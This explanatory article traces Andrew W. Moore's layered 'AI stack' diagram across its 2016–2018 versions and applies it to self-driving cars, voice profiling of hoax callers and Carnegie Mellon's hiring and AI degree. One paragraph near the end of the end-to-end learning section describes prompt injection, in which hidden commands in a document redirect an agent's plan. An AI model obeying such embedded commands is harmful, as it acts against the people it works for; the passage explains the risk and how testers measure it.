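# Andrew W. Moore's "AI stack": a layered model for organizing artificial intelligence work

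## What the AI stack is and how its versions differ

The AI stack is a diagram that divides building artificial intelligence (AI) into layers. Computer hardware is at the bottom. The layers above it cover handling data, machine learning, modeling situations and making decisions. Finished systems are at the top, some of which act on their own while others help people. Each layer uses results from the layers below it. Andrew W. Moore promoted the diagram while he was dean of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and used it to explain the field to senators, business managers, statisticians and defence researchers. He redrew it several times between 2016 and 2018, so the list of layers varies.

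Moore's field is machine learning and robotics. He took a doctorate at Cambridge in 1991, joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 1993 and left in 2006 to set up Google's Pittsburgh office, where he became a vice president and led engineering work on advertising, shopping and search. He came back to Carnegie Mellon as dean of computer science in August 2014, according to the university's *Google VP Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science*. He returned to Google to head Google Cloud AI from January 2019, according to Google Cloud's biography, *Andrew W. Moore*. He also sat on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which issued its final report in 2021. Intelligence Community News reported that US Central Command hired him in April 2023 as its first adviser on AI, robotics, cloud computing and data analytics.

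In computing, a stack is a set of components in layers, each of which relies on the ones beneath it. An online shop might have an operating system at the bottom, then a database, then the program that takes orders, then the web pages that customers see. The person who designs the web pages needs to know how to get a price out of the database, but not how the database arranges its files. Some companies use "AI stack" in this sense. *What is an AI stack?*, a guide by Stryker published by IBM, defines it as the technologies, frameworks and infrastructure used to build and run AI systems.

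In *Trying to wrap your brain around AI?*, a January 2018 podcast episode for chief information officers, Laskowski recorded Moore's comparison of the stack to "a large building with many floors". People on each floor work on a problem, using results from the floors below and passing their own results up. A layer in this sense is a kind of work, defined by the job it does for the levels above. Both research groups and software can belong to a layer, and Moore moved between these two uses without comment.

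Moore paired the diagram with a working definition of AI, which is a system that understands the world and uses that understanding to make smart decisions or help a person make them. Laskowski explains that understanding takes two steps. Sensors collect information, such as images or sound, and the system then makes sense of it by comparing it with something it has learned before. Moore said that about half of the engineering in a self-driving car goes into understanding. The car has to find lane markings, notice other cars and pedestrians, and use millions of hours of earlier experience to predict what they will do. Then it has to decide whether to speed up, slow down, brake or switch to different sensors. Under this definition, software that labels photographs but does nothing with the labels would be only one component of an AI system.

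By July 2018 Moore had expanded the two parts of the definition into four verbs: perceive, learn, decide, act. *Being Smart About AI*, a set of slides by Moore, Jordan and colleagues for the board that governs the US National Science Foundation, shows the verbs beside the stack and introduces them by date. The machine of 1965 perceives and acts. Deciding is added in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The slides describe deciding as comparing what would happen after different actions, and the hard part is predicting those effects. In 1997 software engineers wrote rules for that by hand, and by 2003 programs could learn to predict by extrapolating from earlier data. Learning is the last verb to appear in the history, but it is second in the sequence because decisions now draw on learned predictions. The history also suggests that Moore did not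 mean learning as a strict requirement for AI, since one of his milestones was a chess computer that he presented as running on hand-written rules.

In the podcast, Moore used the example of a ride-hailing company that has to decide where to send 5,000 drivers. The example helps distinguish machine learning, modeling and planning, which are easy to confuse.

- Machine learning means programs that improve at a task by finding patterns in data. Here a program might find, from records of past trips, that requests jump when a concert ends.
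- Modeling means building a representation of a situation that a program can use to interpret or predict it. Here that would be a picture of the city tonight, with the drivers where they are and the riders where they will probably appear.
- Planning means searching for the sequence of actions that best meets a goal, such as the set of moves that gives riders the shortest waits.

In Moore's modeling layer, a "model" represents some part of the world, such as a farm, a city or the queue of cargo awaiting customs inspection. This differs from the now common use of the word for a trained program, as in "language model".

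### The versions from 2016 to 2018

Moore had the parts of the diagram before he called it the AI stack. The title of a talk he gave around the end of March 2016, advertised in NSF's *Google-tech to CMU-SCS-tech* (2016), already pairs "Augmented Humans and Autonomy", the two kinds of system at the top of the later diagrams. On 13 July 2016, in *Statistics and Computer Science need each other*, Moore (2016) showed the American Statistical Association five layers running from devices up to decision support. He called them "the full data science stack", and a later slide added autonomy and augmented humans on top.

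He took the same arrangement to Congress that autumn. Moore (2016), in *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, dated 30 November, described the layers from the bottom:

1. device and hardware
2. a "data science kernel" for processing very large amounts of data
3. machine learning
4. modeling
5. decision support, meaning software that assembles facts and compares options so that a person or another program can choose

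These "building block layers", as he called them, power two application areas: autonomous systems and capabilities that augment human performance. The diagram had therefore appeared before the testimony, and it may have appeared before the July talk too.

In the January 2018 podcast, Laskowski announces seven layers but describes six. From top to bottom, these are applications, decision-making systems, the mathematical methods behind those systems, machine learning, data support and hardware. Modeling has no layer of its own. It may have been cut in editing, or the seven may include the two kinds of application as separate layers, and the transcript is consistent with both explanations.

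A formal paper appeared in May 2018. *The AI stack* (Moore, Hebert and Shaneman, 2018) presented the diagram at a conference of SPIE, a society for optics research, as a way to plan defence investment. Its abstract refers to "interdependent technology layers" but does not list them. The list comes from an appendix to *Digital Transformation (DX) Strategy* (MacCalman, 2020), a plan for the US Army's test and evaluation command. The appendix describes nine layers, with ethics running through all of them, and credits the stack to the SPIE paper.

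That is second-hand evidence from two years later, but the appendix probably does reproduce Carnegie Mellon material, whether or not every word of it was in the paper. Its paragraph on data contains a stray reference number, 21, which suggests that someone copied the text from a work with a numbered bibliography. According to the appendix, planning systems rely on optimization, safety, a "knowledge network" and strategic reasoning. The July 2018 slides by Moore and colleagues use almost the same four labels, with "game theory" in place of strategic reasoning.

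Those slides show two forms of the stack, one with four rows and one with seven. The table below lists each stack from top to bottom. The versions divide the work at different points, so their rows match only approximately across columns.

| Kind of work | Moore, Senate testimony, Nov 2016 | Laskowski, podcast, Jan 2018 | SPIE paper, May 2018, as MacCalman lists it | Moore and colleagues, July 2018, short form | Moore and colleagues, July 2018, long form |
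|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished systems | Autonomous systems; augmenting human performance | Applications: autonomous systems and cognitive assistance | Autonomy; human-AI interaction | Autonomy; human-AI interaction | Autonomy; human-AI interaction |
| Choosing what to do | Decision support | Decision-making systems, above optimization methods | Planning and acting, above decision support | Search, plan and prove | Search, plan and prove, above decision support |
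| Modeling | Modeling | None | Modeling | None | Prediction (later "inference"), above statistical modeling |
| Machine learning | Machine learning | Machine learning | Machine learning | Machine learning, deep networks | None |
| Data management | Data science kernel | Data support | Massive data management | None | Massive scale data management |
| Hardware | Device and hardware | Hardware such as graphics chips and flash memory | Device, above computing | Sensors, hardware and cloud | Sensors, hardware and cloud |
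| Number of layers | 5, under 2 application areas | 7 announced, 6 described | 9, plus ethics | 4 | 7 |

### What Moore kept and what he changed

The layers keep the same order in every version, with hardware at the bottom, the choice of actions just below the top, and finished systems at the top. The SPIE abstract names no layers, but Moore and colleagues follow the same order there when they say that institutions invest in AI to take in data, understand what the data mean, speed up decisions, and finally augment people and deploy autonomous systems.

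Moore also kept the idea that upper layers depend on lower ones, and told the senators that each layer builds on those below it. In his analogy of a building with floors, work products only travel upward. Shaneman (2019), one of his co-authors on the SPIE paper, later went further in *The AI Stack*, connecting every layer directly to the ones above and below so that an innovation in one directly affects the others. That wording would also allow influence to travel downward, so that a new planning method could change what people want from the hardware.

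The third constant is the split at the top between autonomous systems and cognitive assistants. In Moore's usage, an autonomous system must make decisions itself, often because a person could not act in time. His examples for the Senate were a car with half a second to react to a collision and a group of satellites that has lost contact with the ground. A cognitive assistant advises or works with a person, as a phone does when it gives a parent directions to a child's dental appointment. The name of this second branch changed from "augmented humans" to "cognitive assistants" to "human-AI interaction". Neither branch sits above the other. MacCalman lists autonomy last, at the top of the stack, in the appendix but reverses the pair in the main text, and the July 2018 slides put both in a single row.

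The versions differ most visibly in their number of layers, though this is probably the least important difference. Moore showed the four-row and seven-row forms in the same talk, then returned to the shorter one for most of the remaining slides, which suggests that he chose the level of detail to suit what he was explaining.

Some other changes do affect where a given piece of work belongs. Planning had no layer in 2016, when decision support was the highest building block. By mid-2018 it had a row above decision support, but the boundary between the two is not sharp. In the podcast, dispatching ride-hailing drivers and emergency workers belongs to the layer of optimizers and planners, while in MacCalman's appendix nearly the same two examples illustrate decision support, one level below planning.

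Machine learning moved even further. It has its own layer in the testimony, the podcast and the nine-layer list, and in the four-row form it fills all the space between hardware and planning. The seven-row form drops the name and fills that space with rows for data management, statistical modeling, prediction and decision support. Moore was probably treating machine learning as a set of methods shared by several kinds of work, which would fit slides that also set machine learning, AI and statistics side by side. He had not dismissed it, since the short form in the same slides features it.

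Modeling narrowed over the same period. In 2016 Moore defined it to include tools for prediction, but in the seven-row form prediction is a separate row. On a later slide that row is called "inference", and everything else is the same. Statisticians use "inference" to mean drawing conclusions from data about whatever produced the data, but engineers usually use it to mean running a trained program on new input. The slides don't show which meaning Moore intended.

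Later versions of the stack explicitly include sensors at the bottom. The testimony's hardware layer consists of processing and storage, and the podcast mentions only graphics chips and flash memory. The nine-layer list has a device layer for sensors, separate from the computing layer of networks, operating systems and programming languages, and sensors come first in the lowest row of the July 2018 slides. Including them brings the diagram closer to Moore's definition of AI, in which a system starts by sensing the world. Ethics appears only in the nine-layer version, where the appendix describes it as permeating the whole stack rather than forming a layer, because people make ethically serious choices at every level when they build a system.

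The term "AI stack" now refers to several different things. The NSCAI, whose members included Moore, cited the SPIE paper when it drew up a stack for its final report, but the stack in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* has different elements, beginning with talent and ending with integration. IBM's stack is a set of tools. AMT Lab's *Arts Organizations & Using the AI Stack*, from 2022 or later, recommends the Carnegie Mellon diagram to arts managers and advises them to start with the lower levels, especially data management.

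## Sorting an AI system into the layers

One can sort a system into the AI stack by listing the steps between its raw input and its final effect, then identifying what each step does for the next one. Sorting individual steps works better than sorting whole systems because most useful systems have parts in nearly every layer.

The table follows the nine-layer list in MacCalman's appendix, from the bottom of the stack to the top. The appendix includes examples for most layers. The table's inputs and outputs are inferred from the jobs MacCalman describes.

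| Layer | Receives | Passes on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Programs and data to process | Processing, storage and communication | The networks and operating systems under everything else |
| Devices | Light, sound and other physical signals | Raw readings | Traffic lights that observe traffic levels |
| Massive data management | Raw readings and stored records | The relevant data, in time to use them | Finding valuable information in a giant dataset |
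| Machine learning | Data, including past examples | Patterns, labels and estimates | Estimating a hoax caller's age and sex from speech |
| Modeling | Patterns, labels and estimates | A representation of the situation | Recognizing emotional states from facial features |
| Decision support | A representation of the situation | Facts and options, compared | Working out where 500 ride-hailing drivers should go |
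| Planning and acting | Options, a goal and limits | A chosen set of actions | Matching kidney donors with patients |
| Human-AI interaction | A chosen action or an assessment | Help or advice for a person | A robot arm on a wheelchair that the user directs by gaze |
| Autonomy | A chosen action | The action itself, with no person in between | A robot that searches rubble for survivors |

Decision support and planning are the hardest pair to separate. A dispatch program is decision support if it shows a manager the likely demand and the waiting times under a few plans. It is planning if it searches the possible assignments and returns the best one, even if the manager still has to approve it.

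The kidney exchange clearly belongs in the planning layer. Many people would give a kidney to a relative whose body would reject it. An exchange lets each of them give to a stranger, while another donor gives to the relative. Each donor can give only once, so choosing one swap rules out others, and the algorithm has to search for the best set of swaps. Moore and colleagues credit this work to Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon.

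Some of the examples MacCalman gives for one layer also belong to others. The traffic lights in the device layer "negotiate with each other" to improve the flow, which is planning. Another device example is a system that recognizes a face from 600 metres away. It has a camera, which is a device, but it uses machine learning to match the face.

### Autonomy or assistance

Moore chooses between an autonomous system and an assistant by asking whether a person could take part in the decision. The examples of autonomy he gave Laskowski were a robot exploring caves in Afghanistan and a satellite that has less than a quarter of a second to act before a solar flare damages it, which is too little time to consult an expert. Where a person can take part, Moore said that an assistant adds value if its advice is better and people are comfortable receiving it, which includes being able to see the justification.

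One system can need both, with the user making the slow decisions and the machine making the fast ones. The user of the wheelchair arm chooses what to reach for by looking at it, but the arm's motors probably need corrections many times a second, which no one could make by gaze.

Moore's test shows when autonomy is necessary, but people also leave systems unsupervised for other reasons. A company might let a program answer customers' emails because that is cheaper, even if an employee would have time to read every reply. MacCalman defines the autonomy layer as systems that make their own decisions without human intervention, so the email program belongs there, although by Moore's test it could have been an assistant. A classification is therefore more informative if it records both whether a person takes part and whether one could.

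### A self-driving car, from sensor to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The computing layer runs every step of the response, and the other layers divide the work roughly as follows:

1. **Devices:** cameras and other sensors record the scene.
2. **Data management:** the car delivers the new readings, and perhaps a stored map, to the programs that need them.
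3. **Machine learning:** a program labels one patch of the image as a pedestrian.
4. **Modeling:** another program places the pedestrian, the car and the lanes in one picture and predicts where everyone will be over the next few seconds.
5. **Decision support:** the car compares the likely results of braking, slowing down and steering around.
6. **Planning:** it chooses to brake and works out how hard.
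7. **Autonomy:** it applies the brakes without waiting for a person.

All of this has to fit into very little time. The car in Moore's Senate testimony had only half a second to react. In the podcast he said that going back to a cloud provider, meaning a company that rents out computers in distant data centres, also costs about half a second. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so the delay is worth

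13.9 m/s × 0.5 s ≈ 7 metres

before the brakes even begin to act. The trip to the cloud would use up the whole of Moore's half-second. A good connection can be much faster than this, and a delay of a twentieth of a second would cost only 0.7 metres, but a car cannot count on having a good connection when someone steps into the road.

As a remedy, Moore described to Laskowski the research of M. Satyanarayanan at Carnegie Mellon, who was trying to run heavy real-time calculations on machines within 100 feet (about 30 metres) of the user. Moore considered this among the most important practical AI research of the time. A car at 50 km/h would drive across a circle of that radius in a little over four seconds, so the computer for emergency braking has to be in the car. Work that can wait, such as training the next pedestrian detector on recorded trips, can stay in the cloud.

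The podcast places this research in the data layer, which readers might otherwise assume is about storage. The brakes, at the top of the stack, set the deadline, and that deadline determines where the machines at the bottom have to be.

### Hoax Mayday calls

Moore gave the senators a different example of how the layers work together. Carnegie Mellon researchers led by Rita Singh were profiling people from their voices, and had analysed scores of hoax Mayday calls with US Coast Guard investigators. Moore testified that the team could describe a caller's appearance, background and surroundings from the voice alone. He said the descriptions were accurate enough "to enable significant success in the investigative process", and that the team hoped one day to build physically accurate holograms of people from their voices. He gave no accuracy figures and did not say how many cases the work had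 helped to solve.

*Profiling Hoax Callers* (Singh, Keshet and Hovy, 2016) explains its method in enough detail to sort it into the layers. The first problem is at the device layer. In one radio call, the transmission had removed all frequencies below 240 Hz and above 4,000 Hz. The recording was therefore missing the pitch of speech, which is around 120 Hz for men and 210 Hz for women.

At the machine learning layer, a speech recognizer cuts the call into sounds, and other programs measure fine details of each. One detail is the gap of a few milliseconds between the release of a "p" or "t" and the start of vocal fold vibration. Speakers cannot control this gap even when they disguise their voices. Further programs then estimate a trait such as height from the sounds that were most informative in training, and combine the estimates.

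The modeling layer would hold the resulting description of the caller and the place. Echoes hint at the size and materials of a room. A recording made on equipment plugged into the wall also carries a faint hum from the power grid, and small changes in the hum's frequency can show when the call happened and on which grid. A missing hum may mean the caller used a battery or was on a boat.

People then receive the profile as decision support, with a measure of confidence. Investigators quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, said they had used it to find suspects, rule them out and support referrals for prosecution, but never as the only evidence. Singh told Professional Mariner to think of the work as "describing" callers rather than identifying them. In Moore's terms, this use is assistance, and it does not require a planning layer.

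Singh and colleagues report no accuracy figure for real hoax calls either, and write that "None of the problems mentioned in this paper are fully solved." Better evidence comes from TIMIT, a collection of clean recordings of 630 American speakers. Alharthi, Zamani and colleagues (2025) estimated the speakers' ages in *Tessellated Linear Model for Age Prediction from Voice*, which Singh co-wrote, and Kacprzak and Kowalczyk (2024) estimated the speakers' heights in *HeightCeleb*. Both teams compared their results with a 2016 method from Singh's group and with guessing the average, which for height means the average for the speaker's sex.

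| Trait | Average error, newer method | Average error, 2016 Carnegie Mellon method | Average error, guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Alharthi and colleagues) | 3.97 years | 5.83 years | 5.55 years |
| Height, men (Kacprzak and Kowalczyk) | 4.81 cm | 5.0 cm | 5.34 cm |
| Height, women (Kacprzak and Kowalczyk) | 4.73 cm | 5.0 cm | 5.24 cm |

For age, the newer method is a real improvement, while the 2016 method did slightly worse than guessing. For height, using the voice makes estimates about half a centimetre more accurate. Kacprzak and Kowalczyk also calculated how often an estimate falls within 2 cm of the true height. Using the voice raised this from 19% to 29% for men, but only from 29% to 30% for women.

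Faces are even harder to predict from a voice. In *Rethinking Voice-Face Correlation*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2023), again with Singh as a co-author, compared voice recordings with 3D face scans of 1,026 people. They could predict only a few facial measurements, most of them around the nose and mouth. Across all the measurements, their squared error was about 5% lower than if they had simply guessed the average.

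Li and colleagues worked under easy conditions, with about two minutes of unemotional speech from each person reading set sentences, while a hoax call may be one shouted word over a bad radio. Accuracy on real calls is probably lower, so Moore's claim about physical appearance looks too strong. His claim about investigations could still be right, because clues about the room, the equipment and the time of the call do not depend on estimating the caller's height. The field is not much closer to settling this. George Mason University's *Profiling hoax callers* (2025) still describes a voice-profiling system as a prototype, and adds blood pressure and degree of intoxication to the list of traits without giving an error rate for any of them.

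### How sorting goes wrong

The sources disagree about where voice profiling belongs. In 2016 Moore listed tools that "create profiles from the physics of speech" under decision support, along with tools that detect emotion. MacCalman's appendix lists voice profiling as the example for machine learning and emotion recognition as the example for modeling.

Each placement is defensible, because voice profiling uses machine learning, produces a representation of a person and helps an investigator decide what to do. But the sources were wrong to assign the whole application to a single layer. If someone says that a project "is in the machine learning layer", it helps to ask which step they mean, what its inputs are and who uses its output.

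A mistake in a low layer can also reach a decision without anyone noticing. To estimate height, Kacprzak and Kowalczyk's system first classifies the speaker as male or female, then applies a separate formula for each. The classifier is right 99.2% of the time, and its mistakes raise the average height error by only 0.04 cm for men and 0.17 cm for women. But men in the recordings are about 14 cm taller than women on average, so the estimate for a woman classified as a man could be wrong by roughly that much. An investigator who sees only the final estimate cannot tell that this happened.

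David Danks, a philosopher who studies AI and was then at Carnegie Mellon, said in an interview for *The Balance of AI, Ethics and the Military* (Maderer, 2019) that in practice military staff no longer look at raw data, because machine learning models have already shaped what they see. He worried less about robot soldiers than about a person bombing a hospital because a program had misclassified the building. The person makes that decision and the system is formally an assistant, but the error came in several layers below the decision.

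It helps somewhat if a layer passes up its uncertainty along with its answer. Li and colleagues trained their program to estimate its own uncertainty so that it could refer doubtful recordings to a human expert. When they kept only the half of the recordings with the lowest uncertainty, the program's advantage over guessing rose from about 5% to about 16%. That is still a weak result, but the layer above could at least give more weight to the more certain estimates.

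### When one model does the work of several layers

So far each step has been a separate piece of software. End-to-end learning instead trains one model to go from raw input to final output, without separately built stages between. The idea is older than the stack. ALVINN, a neural network developed at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, took in camera and laser readings and produced steering angles. Some current driving systems work on the same principle at far larger scale, and some robot models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Such systems may have no separate part for modeling, decision support or planning.

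Voice profiling has changed in the same way. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio language models, which are chatbots that accept sound as well as text. An encoder turns the recording into numbers, the system joins these to the user's written question, and a language model produces the answer. Unlike Singh's pipeline, these systems have no purpose-built step that cuts the speech into sounds or measures the timing of a "p", and the researchers did not train the models for the task. On more than 22,000 clips, the open models were right about gender 92.89% of the time on average, but only 30.51% for age and 25.02% for weight.

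One could object that Moore's middle layers no longer describe anything real. His own four-row version had already merged most of them into a single machine learning row, but it kept planning separate, and an end-to-end model can handle planning too.

The layers can still help identify separate jobs to test, even where they don't correspond to separate parts. For example, one model may both estimate a speaker's traits and decide whether to reveal them. Wang and colleagues tested jobs separately in much this way. They gave models the transcript without the sound, to check whether the information came from the voice or the words. They fed in empty audio to see what the models would answer by default. They also counted refusals separately from correct answers. GPT-4o-Audio scored zero on weight because it refused every question about it, so its score doesn't show whether it could have estimated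 weight.

*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) similarly separates an estimate from a decision. The researchers played recordings of children to audio models and asked for the speaker's age, but also whether the speaker was over 13 and over 18. One set of recordings came from 28 children aged 5 to 10, so any "yes" for that set was an error. The researchers treated an error rate above 5% on the over-13 question as too high for a system meant to keep children out. They chose this figure themselves because no regulation or earlier study supplied one.

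Testing jobs from outside is a weaker check than inspecting parts, though. If a car with separate programs for each stage fails to brake, an engineer can check whether the perception program's list of objects included the pedestrian. With a single model, the engineer knows only that the car did not brake, not whether the model missed the pedestrian or detected one and predicted the wrong path. An engineer could train the model to output what it detects, but that would not prove that the model used the detection in controlling the car.

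The stack assumes that data come up from below and that goals come from somewhere else. Language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, receive both the task and the document they are working on in the same stream of text. Ordinary computers enforce a separation of this kind, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer hardware researchers, because their hardware can mark stored data so that the machine will not run it as a program. If a document contains a hidden command, an agent may obey it, an attack known as prompt injection. Data from the bottom of the stack have then changed the plan at the top without passing through any layer where a program could have stopped them. A tester can plant such commands in documents and count how often the agent follows them, but even an agent with a low count has no enforced separation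 between data and instructions.

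## Choosing research priorities, hiring and designing courses

Moore used the layers to sort people as well as software. He told Laskowski that picturing the stack as a building helped Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science hire faculty and match graduate students with areas that excited them. Someone who works on machine learning algorithms can look to the floors above for colleagues who will put the algorithms to important uses, and to the floors below for colleagues who can supply computing power, split large datasets across many machines and keep delays short.

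Suppose a new student wants to build better pedestrian detectors for cars. A list of departments might lead her only to the computer vision researchers. Using the stack, she would also ask who stores the recordings of past trips and who is writing the planning software that will use her detector's output. If nobody is doing one of these jobs, the school has found a gap. The stack doesn't help much in deciding whether to fill the gap with a new professor, a partnership or a rented service. It also doesn't help a dean choose between two gaps when she can afford to fill only one.

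Moore showed a small map of this kind to the National Science Board in July 2018. His slides put the researcher Henny Admoni's work under human-AI interaction and a project by the contractor Leidos under autonomy. Carnegie Mellon had supplied the autonomy for the Leidos project.

It is unclear whether the stack changed any decisions. Moore gave Laskowski no example of a hire or a student placement that would have gone differently without it, and neither his Senate testimony nor the university's announcements from these years include one. His claim is plausible, since a dean who recruits for several departments needs some shared way to organize the field. But the school was already strong in most of these areas and would probably have kept hiring in them without the stack.

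### The CMU AI initiative

In June 2017 the school launched CMU AI, an initiative to connect the AI work of its seven departments. According to the university's announcement, Spice's *Carnegie Mellon Solidifies Leadership Role in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), it involved more than 100 faculty members and nearly 1,000 students. Moore had given the Senate almost the same numbers seven months earlier, so the initiative probably began by regrouping people already there.

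Moore directed it with four colleagues: Jaime Carbonell from language technologies, Martial Hebert from robotics, Manuela Veloso from machine learning, and Tuomas Sandholm, who had worked on kidney exchanges. Hebert, who co-wrote the SPIE paper on the stack a year later, said AI's disciplines differ so much that it is hard to have top expertise in all of them in one place.

In arguing for the initiative, Moore said that he and his colleagues had covered the component parts of AI well but needed to think seriously about "the science of putting it all together", as Vanian (2017) reported in *Carnegie Mellon's AI Program Aims to Better Prepare Students*. A robot or a digital assistant needs several AI technologies at once, but students and professors usually concentrate on one. Moore said he had learned at Google that few people could combine these technologies.

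The stack is a reasonable starting point for such a science because it lists the places where parts have to meet, but it doesn't explain how to make them work together. A pedestrian detector and a braking planner might each pass their own tests and still fail together, for example if the planner relies on a new reading every twentieth of a second and the detector sometimes takes three times as long. Someone has to specify the timing, format and treatment of uncertainty at each boundary, which Moore's diagram doesn't do.

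### The undergraduate degree

In May 2018, Carnegie Mellon announced the first undergraduate degree in AI at a US university, according to Spice's *Carnegie Mellon Launches Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The university already taught nearly two dozen courses in AI and related fields. But the degree's director, Reid Simmons, said in EdScoop's *What the country's first undergrad program in artificial intelligence will look like* that students had no structured way to study the whole subject. They could take courses "here and there", or add a major in robotics or a minor in machine learning.

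AI students get the same grounding in computer science and mathematics as the school's other computer science students. They also study statistics and probability, computational modeling, machine learning and symbolic computation, in which programs manipulate symbols such as logical statements. The school planned to admit 30 to 35 students a year to the program and at first capped it at 100 of the school's about 735 undergraduates.

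Students must also take courses in ethics and social responsibility, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Simmons wanted technical courses to teach some of this too. He told EdScoop that a machine learning course might include a section on fairness and bias, and that computer vision students might do projects for the public good. The nine-layer version of the stack similarly treats ethics as part of every layer.

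Moore's diagram and the degree probably developed in parallel, from ideas that were common in the school. Moore was dean at the time, and the degree's stated aims closely resemble the stack, from the data layer up to the two kinds of finished system. Spice describes the program's purpose as turning large amounts of data into "actionable decisions", and Simmons said it would focus on using complex inputs to make decisions or enhance human abilities. However, the stack isn't mentioned in the announcements of the degree and CMU AI, or in the university's later descriptions of the degree.

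Eighteen students joined in the first year. By May 2020, when the first two graduated, there were 96, according to Spice's *CMU's AI Undergraduate Program Will Confer Its First Degrees* (2020). One of the two, Shashank Ojha, had arrived intending to study computer science with minors in machine learning and robotics. He discovered planning in courses taught by the roboticist Maxim Likhachev, and left for a job in motion planning at Nuro, which makes self-driving delivery vehicles. Moore hoped for this kind of match between a student and a layer, but Ojha credited the courses. The other graduate, Alexander Litzenberger, started a company that uses computer vision to track restaurant orders.

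The degree has stayed small. Blake (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Degree Prioritizes Math Skills* that it had 120 students in August 2026 and has added courses on generative AI, and that Carnegie Mellon University's Qatar campus opened its own version in August 2025. In Pittsburgh, the university's *School of Computer Science Programs* now also lists AI as a minor and an additional major.

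The idea has spread far beyond the program. By 2025 the US had 193 bachelor's programs in AI, according to eWeek's *AI Degree Programs Surge Nationwide, Data Shows*.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence* states that 97% of the class of 2023 were working or in graduate school within six months, with an average salary of $147,250. Blake gives 97% as the figure for the whole School of Computer Science, so it may not describe AI majors in particular. Even if it does, the figure is weak evidence that the curriculum is well designed, because students who can get into this school would probably have found good jobs with an ordinary computer science degree.

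### What Moore asked the Senate for

The 2016 testimony is a better test of the stack as a planning tool, because Moore presented the diagram and his recommendations in the same document. He didn't match the recommendations to layers of the stack, but readers can work out roughly where his three main requests for research belong.

He asked for "a science of safety, dependability, and trust", including new methods of verification and places to test systems. Engineers can check an ordinary program before they release it, but a system that keeps learning may behave differently after the check. The request covers most of the stack, because this difficulty starts in the machine learning layer and the worst consequences are in autonomous systems, where no one is present to catch a mistake.

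Research on human-computer interaction fits more neatly at the top, with cognitive assistants. But one of Moore's examples was a system that can switch a task from a worker to a machine. It would be an assistant before the switch and autonomous after it, so it falls on both sides of the main division in his diagram.

Moore's third request was for the Open Knowledge Network, a proposed public collection of machine-readable data and concepts from science, business, medicine and other fields. He compared it to the early Internet, which had connected separate private networks. The proposed network belongs mainly in the data management layer, although the nine-layer list later included a "knowledge network" among the things planning systems rely on.

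This is the request that the stack supports best. If companies and universities each build their own version of a lower layer, they pay for the same work many times. A shared version could help every application above it. But the stack includes no estimate of how much it would help, and Moore described the cost only as "relatively limited".

Moore credited the other two requests to reports that the White House had published that autumn. He didn't need the stack to find them, though it may have helped him think about them.

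His most prominent request was for more people to work in AI. According to Spice's *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors* (2016), he said at the subcommittee hearing that the US should be preparing one million high school students to join the AI industry, a figure that isn't in his written testimony. He also wanted existing technologists to retrain and federal research strategies to encourage professors to move between universities and industry throughout their careers.

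Moore suggested in writing "star grants", multi-year awards to encourage the top 100 researchers to stay in universities, which some competing countries already offered. He also asked Congress to consider more AI fellowships and research awards long enough for professors to support students until they finished their degrees. He argued that an expert AI graduate adds $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line, and that the supply of such graduates would run out if too many professors left.

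A rough calculation shows how large one million is. If all 193 bachelor's programs in AI admitted 35 students a year, the upper end of Carnegie Mellon's original plan, they would admit

193 × 35 = 6,755 students a year

and would need about 148 years to reach a million. Some programs are surely larger, but Moore must have been thinking mostly of people with broader training in computing. That supply has recently been shrinking. Fortune (2026) reported that undergraduate enrollment in computer and information sciences at four-year institutions was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier.

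Moore's stack has no layer for talent, with good reason, since a layer is a kind of work and every kind of work needs people. But he could have used the layers to divide up the request. He didn't say how many of the 100 star grants should go to researchers in planning and how many to researchers in data management, so whoever awarded them would have had to decide without help from the diagram.

Hardware is the lowest layer of the stack, and Moore called it the foundation, but he made no specific request for chips or for computing time for universities. Perhaps he expected companies to provide enough of both. The NSCAI later included talent and hardware in its own stack.

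### Carbonell's five disciplines

Carbonell, one of Moore's co-directors at CMU AI, divided the field differently in June 2018. He had prepared a written statement for a congressional hearing but missed the hearing because of a medical emergency. The statement appears in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and splits AI into five disciplines that partly overlap:

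- **Sensing** uses vision, sound, touch, radar and so on to form a picture of the surroundings and keep it up to date.
- **Communicating** uses language to convey information, questions or commands, and to record knowledge.
- **Acting** means changing the physical world, for example by moving objects or traveling somewhere.
- **Reasoning** means working out the consequences of possible actions and planning a sequence of them.
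- **Learning** improves the other four.

These are abilities, and Carbonell didn't put them in order. An established research area can combine several of them. Computer vision is mostly sensing with some learning, while robotics is mainly sensing and acting but involves all five. Learning is "cross-cutting", which avoids the trouble Moore had in deciding whether machine learning was a layer, but Carbonell's list doesn't cover computer hardware or data management.

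The skills that Simmons listed for the AI degree fit Carbonell's scheme better than Moore's. They include perception, natural language, reasoning and machine learning, which are close to four of Carbonell's five disciplines. This is further reason to doubt that the curriculum was planned around the stack. The table compares how well the two schemes help to answer some questions that a dean or a funder might ask.

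| Question | Better scheme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply what a project needs, and who can use its results? | Moore's | The layers are in order of dependence |
| Is a shortage of data or computing power holding researchers back? | Moore's | Both have a layer |
| Which abilities does a robot still lack? | Carbonell's | The disciplines are abilities |
| Where does a specialist in language belong? | Carbonell's | Language has a discipline, but Moore's scheme would spread the work over several layers |
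| What should an AI student learn? | Carbonell's, mostly | It is closer to existing courses, but omits data management |
| How much money should each area get? | Neither | Neither includes costs or expected benefits |

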